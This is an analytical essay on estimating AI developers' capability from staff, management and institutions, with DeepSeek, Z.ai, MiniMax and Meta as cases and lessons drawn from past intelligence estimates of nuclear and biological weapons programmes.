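DeepSeek puts an asterisk beside the names of contributors who have left, so an analyst can tell between which two papers someone departed. The table below uses the author lists from the V3 report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

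| Contributor | V3 (December 2024) | V3.2 (December 2025) | V4 (first half of 2026) | V4.1 Flash (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuli Luo (Key Team) | Left | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Chong Ruan (Key Team) | Present | Left | Left | Absent |
| Daya Guo (Key Team) | Present | Present | Left | Absent |
| Bingxuan Wang (Key Team) | Present | Present | Left | Absent |
| Guanting Chen | Present | Present | Present | Left |

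At least four of the 31 members of the Key Team had left by mid-2026. Guo is probably the most serious loss, since he was a core contributor to both R1 and an earlier coding model. Three other members, Damai Dai, Dejian Yang and Deli Chen, were still on the September list without an asterisk.

The lists give a rough idea of recruitment too. Among researchers and engineers whose first names begin with A, B or C, there are 16 names for V4 and 24 for V4.1 Flash. Thirteen are on both lists and 11 are new. Of the three missing from the newer list, two already had asterisks. The third did not, and may have left or just not worked on the newer model. The sample is small, and some of the new names may belong to existing employees who had been working on something else, but DeepSeek appears to have been adding contributors faster than it was losing them.

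A raw count of asterisks can exaggerate the loss of staff, because some probably mark student interns whose placements ended. It can also miss departures, because someone who leaves before work on the next model starts may not appear in that model's list of contributors.

Where departing staff go also matters. Luo later joined the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi to work on its MiMo models. Her move should lower an estimate of DeepSeek's capability but not of China's. A researcher who leaves DeepSeek for an American developer takes skills out of the country, along with knowledge that DeepSeek has not published.

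### Exceptional researchers or many competent engineers

People disagree about how much it matters when a few researchers leave a developer. Some think a handful of researchers choose the ideas that work, and the rest of the staff could do little without them. Others think training a frontier model is a large engineering project, and a developer with enough competent people can replace almost anyone.

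Employers have paid as if the first view were true. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had a reason to make his competitor look desperate, but even much smaller offers would mean that Meta valued one researcher more than a large team of ordinary engineers. Such offers are weak evidence of what those people would achieve, because the employer may be wrong or may be paying partly for what a researcher knows about a rival's methods.

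DeepSeek's record since the departures partly supports the second view. It released V4 after Ruan had left, and V4.1 Flash after Guo and Wang had left too. But Guo and Wang had contributed to V4, so their absence could affect only later models. V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's tests, whereas R1 had followed o1 by four months. The longer lag does not show that the departures hurt DeepSeek, because the two lags come from different kinds of comparison and DeepSeek was also short of chips.

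Alibaba may provide a clearer test of how much exceptional individuals matter. Junyang Lin, who led technical work on its Qwen models, left in March 2026 and founded a start-up with money from Tencent. Alibaba kept its chips and most of its engineers, while Lin has far fewer of both. If the Qwen models that Alibaba began after March use compute as efficiently as earlier ones, Lin was replaceable. If Lin's company produces strong models with a small team, exceptional individuals matter more than Alibaba's continued success would suggest. Neither result will mean much before 2027, because models take months to train and Alibaba already had others under way when he left.

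Among o1 authors, the mean citation count is 13 times the median, compared with about four times among DeepSeek authors. Zegart and Johnston take this as a sign that DeepSeek depends less on a few stars. It is a weak sign, since a famous paper from ten years ago can give someone a huge total regardless of their current work.

For a developer following the leaders, the number of competent engineers is probably a better guide to the next year's progress than the presence of exceptional researchers. Most of what it needs to do is difficult but known work, such as building practice tasks and keeping thousands of chips busy. Exceptional researchers matter more over several years, or when a developer is trying to find a method that nobody else has.

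An assessor can count how many people have each scarce skill. Suppose each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving within a year. A developer with one specialist then has a 20% chance of losing the skill. With three, the chance that all of them leave is 0.2³, or less than 1%, if they decide independently. The real risk is higher because colleagues often leave together to found a company. Even so, losing one of three specialists matters much less than losing the only one.

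### Indicators and how they mislead

These are the main indicators of a developer's staff, none of which measures skill directly.

| Indicator | What it measures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Names on every major paper | Long-serving contributors | Leaves out important recent recruits |
| Core contributors to one paper | Who led that project | They may have left, and other projects may have other leaders |
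| Number of listed authors | Roughly how many people worked on a model | Grows when a developer starts to credit more kinds of staff |
| Headcount | Size of the organisation | Includes sales and support staff |
| Past affiliations | Where people have published | Merges namesakes and misses study that led to no publication |
| Citations | Past academic influence | Lag behind skill, and rise for everyone on a famous paper |
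| Job postings | Skills that a developer wants more of | Can reflect a shortage, a plan or a routine replacement |
| Required experience | Minimum years that employers ask for | Depends on hiring customs, law and the treatment of missing figures |
| Departures | Loss of particular people | Include interns, and affect releases only months later |
| Pay offers | What an employer thinks someone is worth | Employers can be wrong, and rivals may exaggerate the sums |

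## Assessing management, working methods and institutions

Skilled staff achieve less if their leaders divide chips among competing managers instead of giving them to the most promising experiments. Outsiders mostly hear about these decisions through anecdotes, which they interpret differently once they know how the company has done. After R1, many people saw DeepSeek's small, young team as a reason for its success, but they might have seen the same team as inexperienced if R1 had failed.

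Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2014), in *The New Empirical Economics of Management*, warn about this "halo effect". They cite Enron, which business writers praised for its flat structure and rapid promotion of young graduates until accounting fraud brought the company down. In their own method, the person who judges a company's management does not know the company's results.

### How the World Management Survey scores a company

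The World Management Survey scores 18 management practices from 1 to 5 against written descriptions. A factory scores 1 for tracking performance if it leaves some processes untracked and its measures don't show directly whether it is meeting its objectives. It scores 5 if it tracks performance continuously and shares the results with all staff. Other practices include setting targets, promoting people and dealing with poor performers.

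In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (2007), Bloom and Van Reenen used the method on 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Business students telephoned plant managers and asked open questions, such as how they promoted employees, then pressed for examples until they could score the answers. The managers did not know they were being scored. The students knew nothing about the companies' finances, and most of the companies were too small to be well known. Bloom and Van Reenen took the performance figures from company accounts.

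In later rounds, a second person listened in on almost three-quarters of the interviews and scored them separately. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.887, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a different interviewer spoke to a different manager at the same company, usually at another plant, the correlation fell to 0.73 for 64 companies in the first study and 0.51 for 222 companies in later rounds. Real differences between plants explain part of the drop, but the scores clearly depend more on who answers the questions than on who scores the answers. Agreement between two analysts about the same interview is therefore weak evidence that the interview was typical.

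A score averaged over many management practices is more reliable than the score for one practice. Bloom and Van Reenen attributed 42% of the variation in single-practice scores to measurement error, but only 25% of the variation in the average of all 18. Averaging would probably have removed more error if several managers had answered the questions instead of one. Scores were highest in interviews with senior managers on Friday mornings and lowest in those with junior managers on Monday afternoons, so the researchers corrected for these differences.

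Companies with higher management scores are more productive. In the first study, productivity was 3.2% to 7.5% higher at the upper quartile of scores than at the lower quartile. In later data, it was about 15% higher for each standard deviation, which is roughly a company's typical distance from the average score. These are correlations, and a successful company may be able to afford better managers. An experiment in India provides better evidence that good management raises productivity. Researchers gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai and compared them with other plants. Productivity rose by about 20% as management scores rose by two standard deviations, or about 10% for each one.

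### Why the results may not apply to AI developers

The survey measures how efficiently an organisation delivers its existing products. Its designers left out strategy and innovation because they did not feel they could say which choices are better on average. An AI developer's most important decisions are about strategy and innovation, such as which untested method should get most of next year's chips.

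The evidence from research and public service is mixed. Bloom and colleagues cite a study in which better-managed British university departments scored higher for both research and teaching. They also cite a study of 4,721 Nigerian civil service projects, in which organisations with high management scores completed fewer projects and those that delegated more completed more. The Nigerian study's researchers suspected that close monitoring had weakened officials' own motivation, which could happen to scientists too.

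McKinsey's *How the best labs manage talent* covers 4,500 researchers in 260 academic and industrial laboratories. Talent management had the strongest correlation with performance, but McKinsey sells management advice, and correlation doesn't establish causation. A project at Harvard Business School adapted the World Management Survey to more than 130 medical research laboratories because little was known about management's role in them. No similar survey of AI developers appears to exist.

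Even if the factory results carried over to AI, the effect might be too small to detect. A 15% difference in productivity is tiny compared with the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same developer. Management may matter far more in AI than in manufacturing, but nobody has shown this, and there are too few developers to test it well. With a dozen developers, the correlation between management scores and results would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

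National averages can't replace an assessment of the developer itself. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, which uses data from more than 10,000 organisations, describes Chinese manufacturers as poorly managed on average. That average is a poor guide to DeepSeek, because companies in the same country differ so much. In the 2007 study of four Western countries, only 2% of the variation in management scores was between countries.

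### A scoring guide for AI developers

The survey's written descriptions and separate scorers are still useful because they let other people check the judgements. This guide applies them to five practices that probably affect how much a developer gets from its staff and chips.

| Practice | Evidence that outsiders can find | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating compute among teams | Company accounts, staff descriptions of queues and quotas, number of models in training at once | Senior managers keep chips that their teams leave idle | Leaders review each team's share regularly using test results, and staff can name a project that lost its chips |
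| Getting from an idea to a tested result | Dates of papers, code changes and releases, staff accounts of approvals | A small experiment takes weeks to approve, and teams test ideas in ways that others can't compare | A researcher can start a small experiment within a day, and everyone knows what result earns a larger one |
| Handling failed training runs | Technical reports, conference talks, delayed or cancelled models | Teams hide failures or restart without finding the cause | Staff catch faults early, record the cause and change the next run |
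| Settling disputes over the final model | Accounts from both sides, departures after a release, published comparisons of methods | Seniority or threats to leave decide what goes in | Teams agree on a test beforehand, one person decides on time, and the losers keep contributing |
| Reliability of engineering | Outages, corrections after release, support in other companies' software, outsiders' attempts to reproduce scores | Customers find basic faults, and published scores are hard to reproduce | The model works properly on the first day, and outsiders get the published scores |

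A score of 3 means that the developer follows the practice unevenly or that the practice depends on one or two people. If there is no direct evidence about a practice, the scorer should leave the score blank, because a 3 would make missing evidence look like average management.

An assessor can rarely interview a rival's engineers, and scorers already know which models succeeded. One person can therefore collect the evidence and remove the developer's name, its benchmark results and any mention of how its models were received. Two others then score the extracts separately, noting which passage led to each score. They should also guess which developer the extracts describe. If scores are higher when the scorers recognise a successful company, the halo effect is probably biasing the scores.

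The evidence should come from independent sources where possible, such as a former employee, a business partner and a technical paper. Five articles that repeat one former employee's story count as one source.

### What visitors found in Chinese laboratories

In late April 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers visited most of China's leading AI developers. Their accounts are unusually detailed, but they came from the same trip and often from the same conversations, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent accounts would be.

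Nathan Lambert, one of the visitors, described the labs' working culture that May in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He found researchers willing to do unglamorous work and less inclined than Americans to fight for their own ideas. He thinks this helps because a developer must drop some good individual ideas to get the best overall model. He also noted that many core contributors were still students, who adapted quickly to new methods.

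China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warned that its sources were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The visitors usually met only a few people at each company. The Beijing News quoted one of the people they met, anonymously, as saying the exchange was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied to Lambert that the rivalry between labs was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor.

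Some accounts conflict. White (2026), in *Eight Days in China*, saw about six engineers at their desks in one laboratory on a holiday weekend, and thought it a myth that Chinese staff work much longer hours. Interconnected reported that some researchers worked through a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the hallway. Both accounts may be accurate, since they could describe different companies. White also wrote that Z.ai had trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, but later in the same article wrote that about 80% of Z.ai's chips were Nvidia's and that it still did most of its production training on Nvidia chips. GLM-5 may have been an exception, but an assessor would need Z.ai's technical report to find out.

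Specific claims are more useful than general impressions because an assessor can check them. An engineer at Z.ai told White that his team had a month before each launch to make sure the new model would run well in SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for serving models. The change records of both programs are public, so an assessor can see when each program added support for each Z.ai model.

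Other claims are harder to interpret. Some laboratories told Interconnected's Kevin Xu that they split their chips 3:1:1 between research, pre-training and the later stages of training. That puts 40% into training, whereas Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took only 12% of Z.ai's research spending on compute and 23% of MiniMax's. Both could be right if the laboratories count trial runs as training. Either way, the split doesn't show whether the chips went to the right projects.

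Provisional scores from these accounts might look like this:

| Developer | Practice | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reliability of engineering | An engineer describes a month of preparation before each launch | 3 to 5 |
| DeepSeek | Settling disputes | White reports that staff can propose any idea and that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, makes the final decision | 3 to 4 |
| Several laboratories | Getting from an idea to a tested result | Interconnected reports that interns get the same data, computing and systems access as employees | 3 to 5 |
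| One unnamed company | Settling disputes | White heard that two teams hid results from each other to win the next internal demonstration | 1 to 3 |
| Several laboratories | Allocating compute | Managers describe how they divide their chips | No score |

The ranges are wide because each score depends on one or two informants. DeepSeek doesn't get a 5 because nobody has described how decisions are made when Liang is wrong. The unnamed company could deserve more than a 1, since some managers set up competing teams deliberately and White considered the rivalry constructive. However, competing teams still use chips twice on the same problem.

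### Llama 4 and the limits of explaining a failure

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known recent case of a developer with ample resources producing disappointing models. In April 2025 Meta released two, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. It reported training Behemoth on 32,000 chips, about 16 times the number DeepSeek had reported for R1's base model.

At the launch, Meta advertised a high Arena rating for Maverick, but the rating belonged to a special version tuned for conversation, and the released version ranked far lower. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the rated version was a special one. When users complained of uneven quality, Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that the company had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that outside services would need several days to set them up properly.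 Meta didn't release Behemoth that spring. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

The explanations for what went wrong are less well documented. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's executives were frustrated with the Behemoth team. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. LeCun knew the company well, but he had left after disagreeing with its direction. An anonymous online post also accused Meta of training on test questions, which Al-Dahle denied.

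The claim that office politics ruined Llama is still a rumour. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the organisation was "heavily rumored" to have collapsed as people pursued their own interests within a hierarchy. He had also discussed the effect of Meta's culture on Llama in an earlier podcast that Lawfare carried, but that isn't independent confirmation because he is the source in both cases.

On this evidence, Meta's engineering reliability for the Llama 4 launch might score 2, because users ran into faults that a month of preparation like Z.ai's could have prevented. How Meta settles disputes should get no score. Behemoth's delay is weak evidence of how Meta handles failed runs, since holding back a poor model can be good management. Meta's leaders were clearly dissatisfied, but the cause could have been a bad technical choice, weak data, internal conflict or a combination of these. Giving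 Meta low scores for everything because the models disappointed would be judging management by results, the same mistake people made when they praised Enron before its collapse.

### What company filings add

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose information that private rivals keep secret. Denain and Wu got their figures for research spending on compute from the Hong Kong listings of MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese).

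The filings also include headcounts. Z.ai's prospectus gave 883 employees at the end of June 2025, and MiniMax's gave 385 at the end of September. Estimates for unlisted DeepSeek in 2026, by contrast, range from about 300 to about 400. Dividing each company's research spending on compute by its headcount gives a rough idea of how well it equips its staff:

- Z.ai: $216 million ÷ 883 ≈ $245,000 per employee
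- MiniMax: $141 million ÷ 385 ≈ $366,000 per employee

MiniMax spent about 50% more per employee than Z.ai. Its researchers may have had more chips for experiments, or Z.ai may have employed more people in sales and customer support. An assessor can narrow this down by counting only research staff. The comparison also doesn't account for the price each company paid for its chips.

Filings give some idea of how long a developer can fund its work. Z.ai raised about $558 million from its listing, according to White. That would cover research compute for about two and a half years at $216 million a year, but for only about 14 months if spending doubled each year. Salaries would shorten this period and revenue would lengthen it.

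Auditors check a company's spending figures but not its claims about its culture or technical lead, which it makes partly to attract investors. The figures in the two prospectuses end in mid-to-late 2025, before GLM-5.2 and most of the other models that evaluators tested in 2026. Moonshot and ByteDance publish nothing comparable, so an assessor shouldn't assume that they spend in the same proportions.

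### How institutions help and harm

Governments, investors and security rules limit a developer's managers. An assessor should ask how each one changes what the developer can do by the date in question, because the same institution often both helps and hinders the developer.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July conference in Shanghai, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Investors value it partly because they expect the state to guarantee its long-term success, so it can spend years on research without worrying much about sales. But state shareholders can put off foreign customers, so Chinese companies with plans abroad often resist giving the state a stake. State ownership probably makes DeepSeek more likely to exist in five years but less likely to win foreign business customers next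 year, so its effect on a forecast depends on the forecast's purpose.

Local governments offer Chinese developers offices, faster logistics, some computing and access to senior officials, and companies often value that access most. Local officials are judged on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so they may prefer a project that employs many people to one that produces a better model. Lambert found plenty of signs of government help during his visit but could not tell how much it mattered. Announced subsidies are therefore weak evidence of capability unless an assessor can trace them to chips, electricity or staff.

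State support also makes it harder to judge management from a company's survival. Scur, Ohlmacher and Van Reenen (2024) found that the link between structured management and company size is stronger in countries with more open markets. A large company in a protected market may have grown because of its connections.

Beijing also controls who can invest. White reports that in April 2026 regulators told several developers, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. Moonshot still raised $2 billion that spring in a round led by the venture arm of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The rule seems to have affected who invests more than how much they invest, at least for a company this popular. Also in April, the government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up founded by Chinese engineers, and barred Manus executives from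 leaving China. Such measures keep people and technology in the country, but they may also persuade founders to start their next company elsewhere.

American export controls reduce the number of chips a Chinese developer can use, but an estimate of its compute already accounts for this. The controls also take up engineers' time. People at the Shanghai conference said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that adapting models to domestic chips was a further burden. If 20 of a developer's 100 engineers are adapting models, the developer has lost a fifth of its engineering effort for now, though those 20 will become more valuable if the supply of Nvidia chips stops. An assessor should count the lost time only once, either as a lower score for engineering or as a separate deduction.

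Graylin thinks the controls hurt Chinese developers, but he expects further tightening to have less effect because they have organised their work around the shortage. He notes that supporters of the controls see the extra work and the two-generation gap as the intended result.

State direction is harder to observe. Lambert saw no sign that senior officials influenced technical decisions, and Chinese laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. Yet in July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most capable models. Graylin offers three explanations: the laboratories may not have been told, officials may disagree, or the limits may be narrower than reported.

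Limits of this kind would make Chinese developers harder to assess. Evaluators could no longer run the best Chinese models on their own servers, so the best model they could test might fall further behind the developers' real capability. The developers would keep more of their methods from competitors, but they would lose the free testing that outside users provide and some foreign income, which Graylin describes as a growing share of their revenue.

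Secrecy inside a company involves a similar trade-off. Chinese interns with full access to data and systems can test an idea quickly, and their internships often last one or two years, according to Interconnected. When they leave, they take the developer's methods with them. Lambert says OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, and candidates for Google's internships worry about being kept away from important work. These restrictions probably protect American methods better, but they also leave fewer people able to spot a mistake or combine ideas from different teams.

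Some Chinese developers have accepted a less obvious security risk. China Chatbot describes meeting technicians who built their models with Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic makes but does not offer in China. The tool makes them faster, but it sends parts of their code to a competitor's servers, and Anthropic can cut off any account it identifies. An assessor who gives such a developer a high score for speed should check how quickly it works with its own tools.

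## What past estimates of weapons programmes got right and wrong

Intelligence agencies have tried since the 1940s to judge the skill and organisation of foreign weapons programmes. Historians now know how most of those programmes turned out, so we can check whether such judgements improve an estimate. The record is mixed. Analysts who counted resources overestimated some programmes and underestimated others, and some made their estimates worse by also judging skill.

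| Programme | What analysts counted | What they judged | What they predicted | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942 | Eminent physicists, access to uranium | The Germans knew as much as the Americans | Perhaps a bomb in 1943 | A small research effort and no bomb |
| Soviet Union, 1945 to 1949 | Uranium ore, later heavy water | Soviet industry was too crude | A bomb most probably in mid-1953 | A test in August 1949 |
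| Iraq, 2002 | Aluminium tubes | Iraq had restarted its programme | Probably a bomb within the decade | No programme since 1991 |
| Libya, to 2003 | Purchases of centrifuge equipment | Too little about who could use it | More progress than Libya had made | No enriched uranium, and many parts still in boxes |

### Allied fears of a German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German work, so he assumed that the Germans were equally good scientists and might have started earlier. He was right that they knew a bomb was possible. But in 1942, as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave the work a low priority.

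Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, made a better estimate from public documents. He described his method in *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, a recording held by the American Institute of Physics. Every semester a German journal listed the physics lectures at each university. Peierls thought the lists were impossible to fake, because people nearby would notice if a lecturer wasn't there. Almost all the German physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects, whereas a British or American list would have looked very different. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, was missing, and Peierls concluded that he was up to something. Overall, Peierls had the impression of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

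By the end of 1943 British intelligence had reached a similar conclusion, because it could follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of industrial work. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, would not accept this as final. He cited repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists' early interest in the problem. His caution was reasonable, since a mistake could have been disastrous. But a country could hold plenty of uranium and use it only for small reactor experiments, as Germany did.

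The Alsos mission was a unit under Groves that followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. He called the evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The mission later captured most of the key German scientists and thousands of research documents (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Alsos Mission*, 2014).

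Compton misjudged Germany's organisation more than its skill. He had noticed that Germany had the scientists to work on a bomb, but had no evidence of how many of them were doing so. Peierls looked for that evidence.

### The first Soviet bomb

On 1 July 1949 a joint committee of American agencies completed an estimate of the Soviet atomic programme that counted materials in detail. A covering note from the State Department put the Soviet stock of uranium oxide at 1,325 to 2,150 tons and claimed "definite proof" of a large programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. The committee judged that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. They could also build a reactor with very pure graphite. The committee had not heard even rumours that they had such graphite, but it did not rule this out, and it gave mid-1950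 as the earliest possible date for a bomb.

The committee judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest, according to documents that Burr (2009) collected for the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and 46 months before the most probable one. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the plutonium came from a graphite reactor, so the supply of heavy water had not held the programme back. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September because they did not yet know about the test three weeks earlier.

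The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency's estimate for the first Soviet atomic bomb had been wrong by only "a few months". This was roughly true of the earliest possible date it had given, but the committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, which was further off. A forecaster who gives both dates can claim whichever proves closer, unless the reader has agreed beforehand which one counts.

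Donald Steury, a CIA historian, traced the error back to 1946. As Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains, the United States had nearly all the world's high-grade uranium ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% uranium. The United States and its allies had also restricted exports of related equipment. In June 1947 analysts concluded that the Soviets had at most a small reactor like the one that the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, and the same interval gives the analysts' date for the earliest possible Soviet bomb:

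June 1947 + 31 months = January 1950

The Soviets tested their first bomb 32 months after starting their first reactor in December 1946, almost exactly the American interval, although Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. Part of this match must be luck, because the Soviets had less developed industry but more outside help. Still, the worst-case calculation was off by only four months. The larger error was in the "most probable" date, which added years that Steury attributes mainly to the belief that shortages and export controls were slowing the programme.

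Analysts had evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium than they estimated. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to produce uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed deliveries to a Soviet uranium factory. Analysts calculated from the calcium shipments that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but rejected the result because their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low to support such a programme.

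Those reserves were 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. Together they contained about 2,600 tons of uranium, enough for more than three and a half years at 60 tons a month. A shortage of ore could limit how many bombs the Soviets eventually built, but it was weak evidence about when they would build the first. The geological surveys also covered the wrong places, because on the July 1949 figures about 82% of the ore was coming from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

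### Groves's judgement of Soviet skill

Some estimates were even worse because they relied on judgments of Soviet skill and industry. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, Groves expected a Soviet bomb to take 20 years. He had consulted the American companies that built his own factories. An official at DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told him that Soviet mechanics were so bad that they "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". The vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build one type of enrichment plant. DuPont's president was closer, estimating that they would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant if they already had the basic plans.

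Espionage explains only part of the error. Burr estimates that it saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it they might have tested between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years ahead of the official forecast and far ahead of Groves's. The Soviets also had help from captured German specialists in uranium production, who could benefit a programme short of good ore because they knew how to process it. That benefit did not depend on Heisenberg, and the Alsos documents contradict Steury's further claim that he had been on the verge of building a bomb.

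Groves judged Soviet skill by what industrialists remembered of ordinary Soviet factories, but a state can give its most important project far better people and equipment than it gives an ammonia plant. Physics papers published in 1939 and 1940 were better evidence. A later RAND study, described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, found from them that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any other country's.

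Peierls and Groves were both judging organisation, but Peierls had recent evidence about the particular people who would have had to do the work. Even specific evidence could be ambiguous. In July 1948 the CIA reported that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" the previous summer (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). That could mean that the managers were incompetent or that they were about to get whatever they asked for.

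Houghton's later book offers another explanation for the difference between the German and Soviet cases. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves had centralised it. Centralisation probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Groves himself was badly wrong about the Soviet Union. In Germany, the Alsos mission could also enter the laboratories.

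### Equipment in Libya and Iraq

From 1997 Libya bought centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It received 20 complete machines and parts for about 200 more, then ordered 10,000 of a newer type. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that it had run only small test groups of machines and had enriched no uranium. Many parts were still in boxes, and Libya had casings for the newer machines but not the rotors, the hardest part to make. It had also bought weapon design documents, but told the inspectors that it had nobody competent to evaluate them.

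American intelligence overestimated Libya's capability, according to research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery described in Koch's *Weapons grade*. Montgomery argues that foreign help can even be counterproductive, since countries such as Libya and Iraq had a lot of it and still failed. Asking how many Libyan engineers had ever built and repaired the machines the programme needed would have given analysts good reason to lower their estimate.

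Counting led American intelligence to underestimate Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimate it in 2002. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the programme employed thousands of people and was far larger than American intelligence had thought. Analysts had not been looking for one of its enrichment methods because the United States had abandoned that method after the Second World War. In 2002, most American agencies concluded that the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had been buying were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that the specialists were right and that Iraq had not restarted the programme since 1991.

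### The argument that management decides

Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) makes the fullest argument that management determines whether a nuclear weapons project succeeds. At least half of the projects begun since 1970 definitely failed, and most of the successful ones took far longer than their leaders had expected, even though equipment and knowledge had spread. Hymans blames rulers who interfered with their scientists and undermined their professionalism. Export controls, safeguards and inspections may also have slowed the projects, and Hymans discusses them in an interview with Keck, *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (2012).

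Hymans compares China with Yugoslavia, among other cases. According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), Nie Rongzhen, who managed the Chinese project, was free to draw on his scientists' professionalism and nationalism, and they succeeded after about five years. Yugoslavia's programme was poorly organised and lost scientists to the West. When Tito, Yugoslavia's leader, ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, they failed to produce one.

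Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares Iraq, which she thinks came close to a bomb, with Libya, which did not. She attributes the difference to state capacity, meaning a government's ability to plan a long project, staff it and check its progress. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled so much of the Libyan state that it could do little of this. In Iraq, she thinks scientists were supervised too little for much of the programme, which let them drift and exaggerate their results. Hymans instead emphasises interference by Saddam Hussein's regime. Both scholars think bad management delayed the Iraqi programme, but they disagree about what was wrong with the management, even with far more evidence than intelligence analysts had at the time.

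If both close control and lack of control can explain a failure, a forecaster who observes either one can't be sure which way to adjust an estimate. The Soviet project also counts against any simple rule that politicians should leave scientists alone, because the secret police managed its facilities directly and it succeeded quickly. Hymans's theory mainly concerns developing countries with weak institutions, and it is more convincing there. But the halo effect can bias judgements of a programme's management once its outcome is known, and nobody has tested the theory by scoring programmes beforehand.

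### Tacit knowledge and Kemp's reply

Sociologists offer a related reason why equipment and documents are not enough. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who described how much they relied on judgement learned from colleagues and tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if tests stopped and the experienced designers retired without training successors, a country could lose part of its ability to design weapons even if it kept the documents.

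They also pointed to countries that built the bomb later. Britain took about five years, from its decision in 1947 to its test in 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The Americans had taken about three years from the start of their full-scale project. The comparison is weak evidence about design skill, because much of the time in any first programme goes into building reactors and producing plutonium, and Britain had far less money and industrial capacity.

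Research on biological weapons programmes has reached similar conclusions about organisation. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises analysts for inferring a capability from equipment and published science without asking whether a particular team could make them work together. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) describes how a new Soviet facility received written procedures from an older one but still needed experienced staff to move there and several more years of work. She also found that secrecy between teams slowed programmes because people could not learn from one another's mistakes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and educated members, but its secrecy and its leader's preference for loyal followers contributed to the failure of its biological programme.

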